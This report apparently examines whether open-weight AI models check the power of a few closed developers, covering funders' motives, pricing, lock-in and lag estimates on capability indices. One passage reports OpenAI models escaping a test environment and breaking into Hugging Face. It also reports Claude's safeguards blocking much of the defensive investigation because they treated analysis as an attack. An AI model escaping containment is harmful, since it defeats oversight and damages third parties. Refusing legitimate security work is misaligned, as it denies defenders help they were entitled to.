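# Open-weight AI models as a check on concentration, and their dependence on a few funders

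## Open weights and the claim that they limit concentration

Developers of open-weight AI models publish the models' weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone can download and run them. Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, Mistral in France, and Amazon, Meta and Nvidia in the United States publish such models. The strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are closed. Customers use them through an app or a programming interface (API), and the weights stay on servers that the developer or a chosen partner controls.

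Few companies can afford to build models at the frontier, the highest capability that any publicly available model has reached. Many technology companies and policy analysts expect open weights to limit the power of those few, because a customer who dislikes the terms of a closed model can switch to an open one. How much open weights limit that power depends on what users get from a published model and who pays to develop the next one.

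### What a downloaded model allows

A language model is essentially a very large file of numbers. In *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, Krywko (2026) compares these numbers to billions or trillions of dials, which an algorithm adjusts during training until the model predicts text well. Most of what the model has learned is stored in those numbers, so anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model.

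Customers of a closed model send in text and get text back, while the developer sets the price, decides which requests to block and chooses when to retire a version. Someone with the weights makes those decisions themselves. They can keep confidential data on their own machines and run the same version for years. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples, to strengthen its safeguards or remove them.

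A firm that runs downloaded weights on its own machines has no supplier who can switch them off. Anthropic's customers lacked this protection on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two most advanced models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. It announced the shutdown the same day. Fable 5 was on sale again by August, but in the meantime its customers could only move to another model.

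In the other episode, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and, in July, broke into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's staff first tried to investigate with Anthropic's Claude models, but the safeguards blocked much of the work because they treated analyzing an attack like launching one. The staff then turned to a version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, that Nvidia had compressed. So one company trained the model, a second altered it, and a third used it for work that the closed models' safeguards had largely blocked.

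Once other people have copied a model's weights, the developer cannot delete those copies. Supporters and critics of open release agree on this. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter in favour of open models, concedes that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warns that a developer who later discovers that a released model is dangerous cannot withdraw it.

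The protection is weaker for most users than for the few with large machines of their own. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the parameters alone take up 2.8 terabytes of fast memory. Most people who use a model of that size will therefore rent it from a hosting company, which a government can regulate. A commentary in Tech Policy Press argues for regulation on the grounds that a US ban would bind Hugging Face and the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, even if it could not affect copies already in private hands. Smaller models are easier to run on private hardware, but they perform less well. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best model that fits on a single server ten index points below the top, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor twenty-three points below.

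### Open weights and open-source AI

People often use "open-weight" and "open-source" as if they meant the same thing. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a separate definition for AI in October 2024, and it asks for a good deal more than weights. Anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. To make those freedoms usable, the developer has to supply three things:

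- the parameters, including the weights;
- the complete code for training and running the system, including the code that filtered the data;
- information about the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system.

Under the third requirement, a developer must describe all the data, explain how it chose and processed them, and list where others can find or buy whatever is obtainable. It need not hand over data that it has no right to share.

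Hardly any well-known developer meets the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the data recipe the definition requires. (Mozilla's page lists ten criteria beside this finding that come from the Initiative's older definition for software, but the data recipe is a requirement of the AI definition.) The Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* notes that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report carry a licence it has approved, but that this does not make them open-source AI. Other licences restrict even what users may do with the weights.

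Some releases include more than the weights. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, points to a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and published the weights, data and training code.

Most everyday uses require little more than the weights, as when a hospital wants to run a model on its own servers. If the developer stops publishing, people who have only the weights can keep adapting the last model, but they would have to work out much of the training method again before they could train a successor. They would also need money and machines, which a licence does not provide.

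### The layers of the industry

Power over AI can concentrate at several points in the supply chain. Gambacorta and Shreeti (2025), economists at the Bank for International Settlements, divide the chain into five layers: hardware, cloud infrastructure, training data, foundation models (large general-purpose models) and applications. They attribute the structure of these markets to factors such as high fixed costs, economies of scale and network effects, which tend to favour large firms. For studying open weights, it is more useful to divide the chain into chips, training, hosting and applications.

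At the chip layer, companies such as Nvidia design processors, manufacturers make them with specialised equipment and materials, and data-centre operators install them in racks of servers. The OECD describes these as connected markets that also depend on energy and networking suppliers.

In training, a developer uses data and processor time to produce a model's weights. The usual measure of training's size is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A developer can save some of this compute through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

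Hosting, or inference, means running a finished model for users. Its cost depends on the model's total and active parameters. Total parameters are all the model's weights, and they determine how much memory a host needs. Active parameters are the ones the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word), and they determine most of the arithmetic. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka's model catalogue lists Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, as "1.1T A55B", which means it has 1.1 trillion parameters in total, of which 55 billion, or 5 per cent, are active for any one token. Applications are products built on top of models, such as coding assistants and customer-service agents.

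Releasing a model's weights affects these layers unevenly. The effect is largest at the training layer, where a newcomer can start from a finished model and skip the largest expense. At the hosting layer, any company with suitable machines can sell the model if the licence allows. Moonshot needed other hosts in July 2026, when it ran out of computing capacity and had to stop taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko that publishing the weights would let Moonshot draw on capacity that other companies had already built. Application makers gain a choice of suppliers. At the chip layer, a release changes little directly, because everyone who runs the model still has to buy or rent processors.

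This unevenness limits how much the releases can reduce overall concentration. A 2026 OECD policy brief found that foundation models had been one of the livelier parts of the AI market over the previous three years, but that structural risks persisted at several layers of the AI supply chain. Central Banking's *US firms dominate entire AI supply chains* reports that researchers at the Bank for International Settlements found large US technology companies, including Nvidia and Apple, operating at every layer. A free model could therefore weaken a company's hold on one market without affecting its position in the next.

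### The counterweight claim

Microsoft published its letter on 24 July 2026, while US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed. Their central claim is that competition keeps the gains of AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands", and that open weights create competition among cloud providers, chip makers and application companies as well as model developers. They add that customers who can take a model elsewhere avoid lock-in to one supplier, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure for society.

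The Brookings commentary warns that a handful of dominant closed providers could capture their regulators and obtain rules that keep new entrants out. In the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), Hrant Kostanyan compares using closed models to renting and using open ones to owning, and reports that three providers account for roughly 88 per cent of US enterprises' use of AI through APIs in live products.

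Many of these people have a commercial interest in open weights. Kostanyan works for Reflection, a start-up that develops open models. Nvidia and AMD, which both signed the letter, sell chips to anyone who wants to run a model, and Amazon rents out the servers. The long list of signatures shows how many businesses would gain from open weights, but it isn't evidence that open weights restrain the leading developers.

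Amodei's reply is more telling because Anthropic sells closed models and did not sign. He accepts that open weights strengthen competition "at least for some use cases" and give customers greater control. He disagrees about safety, doubting that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or that wide access to powerful models helps defenders more than attackers. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has a different objection, writing that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism". OpenAI still signed the letter, though later than most (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

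Some people who worry about concentration think open weights would do too little to limit it. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, warn that open weights will not deliver the democratisation and accountability enthusiasts promised. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, objects to a few private companies deciding who may work at the frontier, but rejects "openness at all costs" and calls for a research commons with enough resources to compete.

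### Two doubts

The claim depends on open models being good enough for customers to switch to them, and they trail the frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. That delay matters little to a company that sorts invoices, since last summer's models already do the job, but it may matter a great deal to a company whose product depends on something only the newest model can do. Nathan Lambert, of the newsletter Interconnects, argues that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open models in "perpetual catch-up". On that view, open weights hold down the price of what AI could do a few months ago, while the leading companies still charge what they like for newer capabilities.

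The other doubt is whether developers will keep releasing open models. Nobody can recall a published model, but its developer doesn't have to publish the next one, and a model that isn't updated soon falls behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the other 29 days of its lag are the time that had passed since then. If the leading funders stopped releasing models, the lag would grow by roughly a day for every day that closed models held their lead.

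Lambert, in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), thinks the long-run future of open models depends more on economics than on ability. Alderson, in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, thinks companies have already begun to withdraw from open weights. Alderson would readily pay ten times today's prices for AI, and a few closed companies with no open competitors could charge that much. Meta, which did more than any other company to popularise open weights, released a closed model in April 2026 before partly returning to open release.

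The funders' location also matters. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, points out that if Europe avoids American closed models by adopting Chinese open ones, it replaces one dependency with another.

The main developers of open-weight models are few. They include OpenAI and Google, though both keep their most capable models closed.

| Developer | Country | Open-weight models |
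|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| DeepSeek | China | R1, V4-Pro |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.6 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | China | GLM-5.3 |
| Amazon | United States | Ergo |
| Meta | United States | Llama |
| Nvidia | United States | Nemotron |
| Thinking Machines | United States | Inkling |
| OpenAI | United States | gpt-oss |
| Google | United States | Gemma 4 |
| Mistral | France | Mistral |

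Other developers also release open-weight models. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026), a survey of early-2026 releases, covers models from Arcee AI in the United States, MiniMax and Ant Group in China, Cohere in Canada and Sarvam in India.

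## Why companies give models away, and what that does to rivals

A company that publishes a model's weights gives up some potential revenue, because other companies can host the model and keep the fees. It also shows competitors what it has built. Profit-seeking companies publish anyway, and *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) treats the decision as a competitive move, for example to cut costs or enter price-sensitive markets. The motive matters because each one lasts only under certain business conditions.

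### What the funder gets in return

Two products are complements if people use them together, like printers and ink. When printers get cheaper, people buy more ink, so an ink maker may be happy to give printers away. Models and chips are also complements, which is why Nvidia has an interest in free models. According to The Daily Upside, business customers who pay nothing for a model have more money left for hardware. Closed developers lose revenue they could have spent designing their own chips.

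Bryan Catanzaro, one of the vice-presidents who run Nvidia's Nemotron models, said in Interconnects' *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro* that the project is "actually a business decision", not charity. His main reason is chip design. Nvidia has to know years ahead which kinds of arithmetic and model structures its processors should speed up, and customers such as Meta keep their costly findings about this secret. That explains why Nvidia trains models, but it could learn the same things from models it never published. The case for publishing rests on his other reason, that Nvidia sells more whenever more people build with AI.

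Lambert expects open-source AI to depend more and more on Nvidia's money, and in Interconnects' *Teaching Everyone to Fish for Tokens* he cites reports that the company is spending $26 billion on the effort. In Interconnects' *The inevitable need for an open model consortium*, he gives three reasons Nvidia might stop: its Nemotron models could compete too well with its biggest customers, those customers could build their own chips and reduce the profits that pay for the models, or Nvidia could do so well that it keeps its chips for itself and builds a closed model. Nvidia and some of its customers already disagree about open models. Its chief executive said American companies should be free to use Chinese open models while OpenAI and Anthropic, both Nvidia customers, were lobbying Washington to shut those models out, according to Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi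 panic* (2026).

Cloud companies have a similar motive. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, says in *Joe Tsai on the Future of Open-Source AI* (Alibaba, 2026) that the company earns money from its open Qwen models because customers train and run them on its machines. He says developers without their own cloud struggle to earn anything directly from an open model. Alibaba would lose this motive if other hosts won the customers, because it would then pay for training while competitors collected the fees. It would also lose the motive if a closed model would earn more than the extra cloud business.

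A company can also publish a model to damage a rival that sells one. Lambert argues that if Meta released the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, a strong model, revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI would grow much more slowly, because both depend on selling access to their models. Meta earns its money elsewhere and would lose less. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) draws the same contrast between OpenAI, for which having the leading model is the business goal, and Meta, which may treat AI as a tool for other goals. This reason for releasing weakens once a company starts to sell access to its own models, because the free version then undercuts the paid one. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, also cite work by the economist Habibi, which found that the incentive to release may decline as a model gets close to the frontier. A company that trails gives up little by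 releasing its model because it has little to sell.

Other companies hope to attract researchers and developers. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj suggest in *Old Moats for New Models* that a large company might use openness to win scarce AI researchers and influence the industry's standards. Catanzaro's experience shows how a company can win developers. In 2006, when he was a graduate student at Berkeley, Nvidia's chief scientist visited and urged people to try CUDA, the company's new system for programming its processors. Catanzaro rewrote a piece of his code in about fifteen minutes, saw it run two hundred times faster, and dropped the hardware he had been using. A company stops attracting people this way when researchers no longer care whether their employer publishes, or when outside developers settle on another family of models.

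Outside developers can also teach a company how to improve its next model. Jamison and Yu tried to estimate how much this is worth, using Hugging Face data on models and their adoption. They found that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs, and concluded that the rest must come from what owners learn and the later adoption this brings. Their method partly builds in that conclusion, because they assume that owners choose openness rationally, set the costs to fit the choices owners made, and infer the long-run benefit from what is needed to justify those choices. If an owner released a model by mistake or for prestige, the method would still attribute the release to long-run benefits.

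Governments have their own reasons to support open models. Microsoft's open letter presents open weights as a way to spread American technology through the economy and keep the country's lead. Smaller states want AI that they control, and Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, thinks open models are probably the only way for most of them to begin. Ukraine is already fine-tuning a national language model, according to an account published by the Tony Blair Institute. Public support could end if the government or budget changes, or if officials decide that releases help a foreign rival or make dangerous abilities too widely available.

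### A ceiling on prices

If several companies host the same open model, each can win customers by charging less, so the price falls towards the cost of running the machines. With only a few closed sellers, by contrast, MIT Sloan considers high markups "all but inevitable". The open model limits those markups because customers compare the two offers. In rough terms, the most that a closed developer can charge for a task is:

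price of the open model + extra value of the closed model's work + cost of switching

The price can't exceed what the task is worth to the customer, and that is the only limit on the price if the open model can't do the task at all.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a company uses a closed model for two tasks and processes a billion tokens a month for each. Sorting invoices is worth $6 per million tokens to the company, and finding faults in complicated software is worth $20. Hosts offer an open model at $2 per million tokens, switching costs nothing, and the closed developer can charge a different price for each task. The developer later releases a model that can also do a new task, which is worth $50 per million tokens to the company and also requires a billion tokens a month.

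| Highest price the closed developer can charge, per million tokens (invented) | No open model | Open model sorts invoices | Open model does both old tasks; closed model adds a new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting invoices | $6 | $2 | $2 |
| Finding software faults | $20 | $20 | $2 |
| New task | none | none | $50 |
| Closed developer's monthly revenue | $26,000 | $22,000 | $54,000 |

The closed developer keeps its premium only on work that open models can't yet do. If the open model were worse at finding software faults, so that its work was worth $12 instead of $20, the closed developer could charge $10, the $2 open price plus the $8 difference in value.

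In the last column, the customer pays $4,000 for work that once cost $26,000, yet the closed developer earns more than twice as much as at the start. So open models can hold down the price of every older task while the leading developers keep getting richer, as long as they keep finding valuable new tasks.

The premium also depends on things other than the model. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, found that Kimi K3 may beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on their own tests, but they still prefer Fable for daily work. They attribute this partly to the tools Anthropic has built around Fable and partly to benchmarks being a poor guide to real work. An open model can also cost more than the price of hosting it. Lambert (2026) argues in *How open model ecosystems compound* that customers who want a finished product and plan little development of their own will almost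 always pay more with an open model, because closed developers spread their costs over so many users.

### A way out for customers

A customer can benefit from an open model without switching to it, because a closed developer has reason to treat a large customer well if it knows that customer could leave within a week. A commentary in Tech Policy Press advises companies to keep a second, open model ready for production while they rely mainly on a closed one. That preparation takes staff time, and it works only if the open model can do the job.

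Switching AI models takes more than changing a line of code, because much of what a company learns about one model is useless with another. After a year, a company knows where its model fails, how to phrase instructions for it and how to check its answers. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies the resulting lock-in with a two-period mathematical model. In the first period, a developer sets its fee and decides which information, tools and rights to share, and a customer adapts the developer's AI model for an application. In the second, a rival appears and the customer can switch. Sharing more makes the adaptation cheaper, but it also makes the rival's model easier to adopt, since the customer can reuse some of the same tools and information.

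What the developer does depends on how strongly the customer's experience ties it to the first model:

- If the tie is weak, keeping the customer would cost too much. The developer shares everything, charges a high fee and lets the customer leave.
- If the tie is stronger, the developer keeps the high fee but shares less, so that leaving becomes harder.
- If the tie is very strong, the developer lowers its fee and shares more again. The low fee encourages the customer to build up experience, and the experience then keeps it from leaving.

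A fairly open developer's customers may therefore be very loyal because they are locked in. The model also gives a reason for caution about compulsory openness. If the law forced the developer in the last case to share everything, the customer would leave in the second period whatever the developer did. The developer would then have no reason to offer a low fee in the first period, and the harm from the higher fee could outweigh the benefit of the extra openness. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap, and find that it can disappear when customers can take their experience with them. These results rest on assumptions about one developer, one customer and one rival, so they show what could happen but not how often it does.

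Unlike a move to a second closed supplier, a move to downloaded weights ends the customer's dependence on someone else's permission.

### A base to build on

Established companies also start from published weights. Nvidia used Meta's Llama weights to build one Nemotron model in October 2024 and a family of reasoning models in May 2025. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that other developers have made more than 300,000 models from Qwen. Xu and colleagues cite a count of more than 150,000 published on Hugging Face. Neither figure measures how many of these models are used.

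Most products built on open-weight models compete with other applications. Azoulay and colleagues expect start-ups to sell adapted versions of models that a few large companies control. The start-ups would depend on those companies much as app makers depend on the owners of smartphone app stores. Someone who fine-tunes Qwen, for example, competes with other makers of specialised tools but still relies on Alibaba for the next version of the model.

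A released model helps rival developers more when it comes with a detailed account of how it was made. Lambert cites two studies which estimate, with a wide margin of error, that research and experiments use about 80 per cent of the computing that goes into a leading model, and the final training run uses the rest. Developers who read about what worked for others can skip many experiments. Lambert thinks Chinese developers save a good deal this way, because they publish thorough technical reports and build on one another's methods. Closed developers can read the same reports, but they probably learn less from them if they are already months ahead.

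Lambert reports that fewer developers now publish their base models, the versions that exist before a model is trained to reason and act as an agent. Outsiders who have only the finished version have less freedom to change how the model works.

### The stock of old models and the flow of new ones

Published models remain available as long as people keep copies, but new releases depend on a funder continuing to pay for them. Old models stay useful for longer than you would expect from their rankings. Lambert says many companies still run processes built on Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024. Old models also keep their faults, because the developer can't update other people's copies.

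The flow of new open releases determines how far open models lag behind closed ones. Suppose the best open model matches what closed models could do three months earlier, and then all open releases stop. If closed models keep improving, the lag after *t* months is 3 + *t* months.

| Months since the last open release | Lag in months |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 |
| 6 | 9 |
| 12 | 15 |
| 24 | 27 |

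Outside developers could slow the growth of the lag by improving the last release. If their work gained one month of progress every four months, the lag after a year would be 12 months instead of 15. They would find it hard to keep up that pace without a new base model.

Open models that have already been released keep customers from paying more for the work those models can do, but only new releases bring down the price of other work. In the invented price example, suppose open releases had stopped once the open model could sort invoices. Sorting invoices would still cost $2, because that model would remain available. But the closed developer could keep charging $20 for finding software faults and $50 for the new task, and would earn $72,000 a month instead of $54,000.

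The outcome is milder if one funder stops and others continue. Suppose the leading open developer is three months behind the frontier and the next is five months behind. If the leader quits, the lag rises to five months and stays there. A change of strategy at one company therefore does limited damage, provided another developer is close behind. But a sharp rise in training costs could affect many open developers at once, as could investors becoming less willing to fund unprofitable companies.

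### The objection that control stays where it was

In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (*Nature*, 2024), Widder, Whittaker and West argue that openness alone does not disturb the concentration of power in AI. They accept that the most open systems let people inspect, reuse and extend a model. But they also examine the other inputs to AI, including data, human labour, software frameworks and computing power, and find that a few large companies still control most of what it takes to build a large model and offer it to many users.

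They add that openness can strengthen those companies. Meta created PyTorch and Google created TensorFlow, both free software frameworks for building AI models. When outside developers learn and use a company's framework, their work fits easily into that company's systems. On this view, companies have used talk of "open" AI to influence regulation while keeping the resources that matter most.

Azoulay and colleagues come to a similar forecast by another route. They doubt that patents or secrecy can keep competitors from learning how to build models. They expect concentration anyway, because a model is worth little without other assets:

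- computing power for training
- the ability to serve a model to many users
- safety and governance procedures
- benchmarks and ways of measuring performance
- training data that isn't public
- a large user base whose activity improves the model

Published weights supply none of these, although a company that rents machines can use them to offer a service of its own.

Open models can help customers without changing the whole industry. A hospital that pays less for a model, or can keep its records on its own machines, is better off even if Nvidia is as powerful as before. This shows that open weights are useful, but it does not rebut Widder, Whittaker and West, who make a narrower claim about power. Microsoft promises more competition in chips in its letter, but Nvidia funds free models because it expects them to increase demand for its processors, which could make the most concentrated part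 of the industry even more profitable.

A better reply is that control of computing power has mattered less for model quality than the objection implies. The leading American developers have far more computing power than the companies that publish open models. Lambert expected this to widen the gap between their models, but wrote in Interconnects in mid-2026 that, surprisingly, it had not. Companies with far less computing power can evidently follow closely, although they may depend on the leaders' discoveries to do so.

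Azoulay and colleagues suggest instead that a single "rogue" technology giant might open its models to hurt other giants, which could keep a few companies from dominating the market. They had Meta in mind but already doubted that it would keep opening its models. This is an odd check on concentrated power because it depends on one very powerful company continuing to find openness profitable. ProMarket argues that openness may help to decentralise control, but only with institutions and incentives that give outsiders a real say in how shared projects develop. Outsiders don't get that say when a single company releases finished weights.

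The objection is strongest for chips and the ability to train frontier models, and weaker for hosting, where open models let more companies compete.

### Who pays for something everyone can use

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves as much for everyone else and the supplier can't easily keep anyone out. Published weights come close to meeting this definition, and they share the usual problem of public goods, which is that each user would prefer that somebody else pay.

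In another invented example, a new open model costs $2 billion to develop, and fifty companies would each gain $100 million from it. Together they would gain $5 billion, so the model is worth making, but no single company would pay for it. If all fifty split the bill, each would pay $40 million and gain $60 million overall. But any one of them would do better by letting the other forty-nine pay. Without an agreement, the model gets made only if some company, such as a chip maker, expects to gain more than $2 billion from it.

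The theory predicts too few releases, but the kinds of models released are a better test of it than the number. Lambert describes an explosion of open-weight models in 2025 and says only the most successful were widely adopted. He sees more and more companies publishing small models that are cheap to make and useful for particular jobs, while the number willing to publish models near the frontier is shrinking. That is roughly what one would expect if funders pay for releases that suit their own business and not for expensive ones that would mostly benefit others.

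Open-source software has partly solved this problem because its users help maintain it. A company that relies on Linux, the free operating system, can fix a fault and contribute the repair, so users share the cost. Lambert points out that AI models lack this feedback. People who download a model may build useful things with it, but the developer still bears almost the whole cost of the next model.

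Some developers are trying to raise money through licences that require companies to pay a share of their revenue if they sell a product or hosting service based on the model. This brings in money from those who benefit, but it makes the model less free and so weakens price competition between hosts. Lambert thinks a consortium will eventually be necessary, with each member paying perhaps a tenth or a fiftieth of the cost in return for early access or a say in the design. But his instinct is that such a project would fail, because training a good model takes a single focused team and a consortium has to please everyone.

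Public subsidies can also leave customers worse off. In Xu and colleagues' model, a small subsidy for customers who use AI sometimes benefits everyone, but it can also lead a developer that had been charging a low fee to raise that fee by more than the subsidy and to share less. This result concerns subsidies for use, and a grant that pays for training on condition that the developer publishes the weights would work differently.

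Lambert expects economics to matter more than ability in the long run because open models are hard to pay for. Open developers have shown they can follow the frontier closely. Many people, companies and governments want their models, but that demand does not pay for training, and he thinks supply depends entirely on which businesses can profit from a release. In his view, open models will most likely become cheaper, more specialised tools for repetitive work while closed ones keep the most valuable markets. He expected Chinese developers to run short of money first, possibly before the end of 2026, and the effect on their models to show three to nine months later. Moonshot was still publishing its best model's weights in November 2026, but on his timetable a shortage that began in December would not show in the models until March 2027 at the earliest.

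## The lag on combined capability indices

The prices closed developers can charge depend partly on how far open models trail them. Published estimates of that lag range from about two months to about ten. Much of the spread arises because people use different tests and different rules for deciding that an open model has caught up, and some are answering different questions.

### How to compute a lag

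An open model's lag is the number of days between the release of the first closed model that scored at least as high and the public release of the open model's weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, had a lag of 64 days at release. It scored 337 on the index that Raschka used, and the first closed model to reach that score was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September 2026.

An open model's lag at release stays fixed unless someone revises the scores, while the current lag is measured for the best open model so far and grows until a better one appears. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro's current lag had grown to 93 days.

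The point gap compares scores on a single date. Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's index on 3 December with 368, which put the gap at 31 points. The lag and the point gap can change independently. If neither side released a higher-scoring model for six months, the gap would still be 31 points but the lag would be six months longer.

### Many benchmarks on one scale

A benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions or tasks, can distinguish between models only within a narrow range of ability, because strong models all score close to 100 per cent on old benchmarks and weak models all score close to zero on new ones. Two models may also have no benchmark in common. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a method for combining results from different benchmarks. Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it updates as new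 results arrive.

The method comes from item response theory, a branch of statistics that examiners use to compare people who answered different questions. It estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark at the same time. In a standard version, the expected score is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent.

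In an invented example with a = 1 throughout, model A scores 88 per cent on an easy benchmark and 50 per cent on a medium one. Model B scores 73 per cent on the medium benchmark and 27 per cent on a hard one. If the medium benchmark's difficulty is set at 0, A's 50 per cent means an ability of 0 and B's 73 per cent means an ability of 1. A's other score then gives the easy benchmark a difficulty of −2, and B's gives the hard one a difficulty of 2. A has never taken the hard benchmark, but the formula predicts it would score 12 per cent. Real results never agree this neatly, so the fitting program looks for the abilities and difficulties whose predicted scores come closest to all the real ones.

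A combined capability index has no natural zero or unit. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two models came out 413 days apart, so one point corresponded to about three weeks of frontier progress in that period. This conversion is only a rule of thumb, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives it some support, because estimated capabilities rose in a roughly straight line over time even though the fit used no dates.

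*Messier* (2026) fitted a simpler version of the formula, which doesn't give each item its own *a*, to a separate collection of test results. Its ranking of 74 models was similar to Epoch AI's, with a rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 would mean an identical order. This is good evidence that the ECI captures something general, but weaker evidence for any particular lag, because a lag depends on the exact order of a few models near the top.

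### Kimi K2.6 as a worked case

Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. In the table that Epoch AI published that May, it has an ECI of 151.60, the highest of any open-weight model listed there. These closed models have scores near or above it:

| Closed model | Release date | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 148.13 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.21 |
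| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 149.71 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.45 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 153.72 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 157.73 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 159.35 |

Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.60, came out 153 days (five months) after Gemini 3 Pro became the first closed model to reach that score. On its release day, Kimi K2.6 trailed GPT-5.4 Pro by 6.1 points. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap rose to 7.8 points.

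The confidence interval for Kimi K2.6's score runs from 148.44 to 159.28, so on this evidence alone its lag could be anywhere from zero to 256 days. The lag would be longest at the low end of the interval, where GPT-5 would be the first closed model to match it. At the high end, no closed model had yet reached its score, and Kimi K2.6 would have held the overall lead for three days.

That range exaggerates the uncertainty because it varies one model's score while holding the others fixed. Errors in the index tend to affect several models at once. If Epoch AI dropped a benchmark on which recent models do unusually well, Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3 Pro might both lose points and stay in the same order. To account for this, Epoch AI refits the whole index many times on random resamples of the results and compares the two models within each refit.

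Even so, a small change in score can change the lag a lot, because the best closed-model score rises in steps. Kimi K2.6 would have had the same 153-day lag with any score above 150.21 and up to 153.45. Its predecessor, Kimi K2.5, came out on 27 January 2026 with a score of 148.22, which put it 173 days behind GPT-5. But if it had scored a tenth of a point less, o3-pro would have been the first closed model to match it, and the lag would have been 231 days.

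### Epoch AI's averages

One release can be lucky or badly timed, so Epoch AI also averages the lag over longer periods. In October 2025, it compared the best open and closed scores over time, starting from January 2023. Open models trailed closed ones by an average of 3.5 months, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months, though Epoch AI's headline gives the lag as three months. The average gap in scores at a given time was 7 points, with an interval from 0 to 14.

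The May 2026 estimate covers 1 January to 28 May. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. The average gap was 8 points, with a 90 per cent interval from 7 to 11.

Epoch AI uses a generous rule for catching up. It counts an open model as level with a closed one if the open model comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the resampled fits, so the closed model can be ahead in up to 95 per cent of them. When Epoch AI required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. Another drawback of the generous rule is that poor data shorten the measured lag, because an open model with fewer benchmark results has a more uncertain score and so meets the 5 per cent threshold more easily.

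The 8-point gap also looks larger than four months. Epoch AI compares it to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The same data therefore support two descriptions, that open models are four months behind or that they are behind by as much as OpenAI's main model improved in eight and a half months. The four-month figure depends on counting near-misses as matches, so the strict figure is more useful for estimating when an open model will equal today's best.

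The current lag also changes abruptly, which averages don't show. Under the strict rule, the best open model was 255 days behind on 19 April 2026. Kimi K2.6 came out the next day and the lag fell to 153 days. By 28 May it was back up to 191, because no scored open model had overtaken Kimi K2.6. Point gaps are just as sensitive to the date. Mozilla found a gap of five ECI points on 1 September 2026, well below the average of eight, but Anthropic released Fable 5.1 the same day, according to Raschka's dates. A comparison a few weeks later could have shown a rather larger gap.

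### Estimates on other scales

The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes two combined indices. Raschka chose its Progress Index because the evaluations in the better-known Intelligence Index change from version to version, which makes old and new scores hard to compare. By his count, several major open releases were two to six months behind on the day their weights came out. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 and Amazon's Ergo was 175.

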